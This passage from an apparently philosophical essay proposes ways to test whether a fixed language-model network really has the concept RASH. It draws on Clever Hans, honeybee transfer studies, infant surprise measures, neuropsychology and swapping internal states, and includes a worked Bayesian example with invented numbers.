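Finally, settling the question requires a test that gives different results for a model that has a concept and one that only performs as if it did. A Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse had been watching for small movements people made when he reached the right number. More sums from questioners who knew the answers would not have revealed this, because Hans would have got them right whether or not he could do arithmetic.

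### Testing a network for RASH

Such a test for the concept RASH could take as the bearer the trained network inside a clinic's chatbot, with its weights fixed. The condition is that the network has an internal state that carries information about rashes, guides its behaviour in many tasks and recombines with other states. The independent reason for this condition is that such a state would explain how learning about one rash helps any thinker with another.

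Researchers who study animals check for transfer to unfamiliar cases. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues reported training honeybees to choose whichever of two colours matched one they had just seen. The bees then matched black-and-white patterns without further training, so they had learned more than a response to particular colours. Researchers could test the network for transfer by inventing a rash that appears only under watch straps and fades for an hour in cold water. They could then ask the network about a patient who takes off her watch after a swim in the sea and sees nothing. The correct answer, which no training text contains, is that she may still have the rash and should look again later.

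Pfungst's method would be to remove the cues. Some cases should use the usual words to describe something other than a rash, such as an itchy red jumper. Others should describe a rash without any of those words. A network that relied on vocabulary would get both kinds wrong.

Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists measure their surprise by how long they look at something. In a 1992 experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds saw a doll on a small stage. A screen hid it, and a hand put a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if there was only one doll. Surprise is easy to measure in a language model, because the model gives a probability to every continuation. After reading that a rash has cleared up completely, it should give "she photographed the rash that evening" a lower probability than after reading that the rash has spread.

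Neuropsychologists try to distinguish knowledge a patient has lost from knowledge the patient can't reach at the moment. A patient who fails on the same items every time, in every task, has probably lost the knowledge, while one whose failures vary probably has trouble reaching it. The rule isn't infallible, but it helps with a network that defines a rash correctly and then gives bad advice about one. Researchers should repeat each case in separate conversations and with different tasks, including explaining, recognising and advising.

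The last step, which is impossible with infants or patients, is to replace the network's state for a rash with its state for a bruise while it processes the text about the poison-ivy rash. If one state guides all its answers, its question should be about a fall instead of plants and its advice about blisters should disappear, but the arms and the date should stay correct. If it has a separate shortcut for each task, one answer will change and the others won't.

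The researchers can also check the test by training small networks on data where shortcuts are enough and others on data where they aren't. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80 per cent of the networks with a shared state pass and 5 per cent of those with shortcuts do. If the probability that a model has a shared state started at 50 per cent, a pass would raise it to about 94 per cent and a failure would lower it to about 17 per cent.

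If the condition holds, a pass would be strong evidence that the network has RASH. Harnad could still object that the network has never had direct contact with the world, but he would need to defend that requirement independently, for instance by showing something that a thinker without such contact can't do. The same procedure fails at the last step for RED, because someone who thinks the concept requires experience would expect the same answers and internal changes from a network that lacks only experience. For JUSTICE, no test of the network alone could show that it answers for its claims, because that depends partly on what people arrange.
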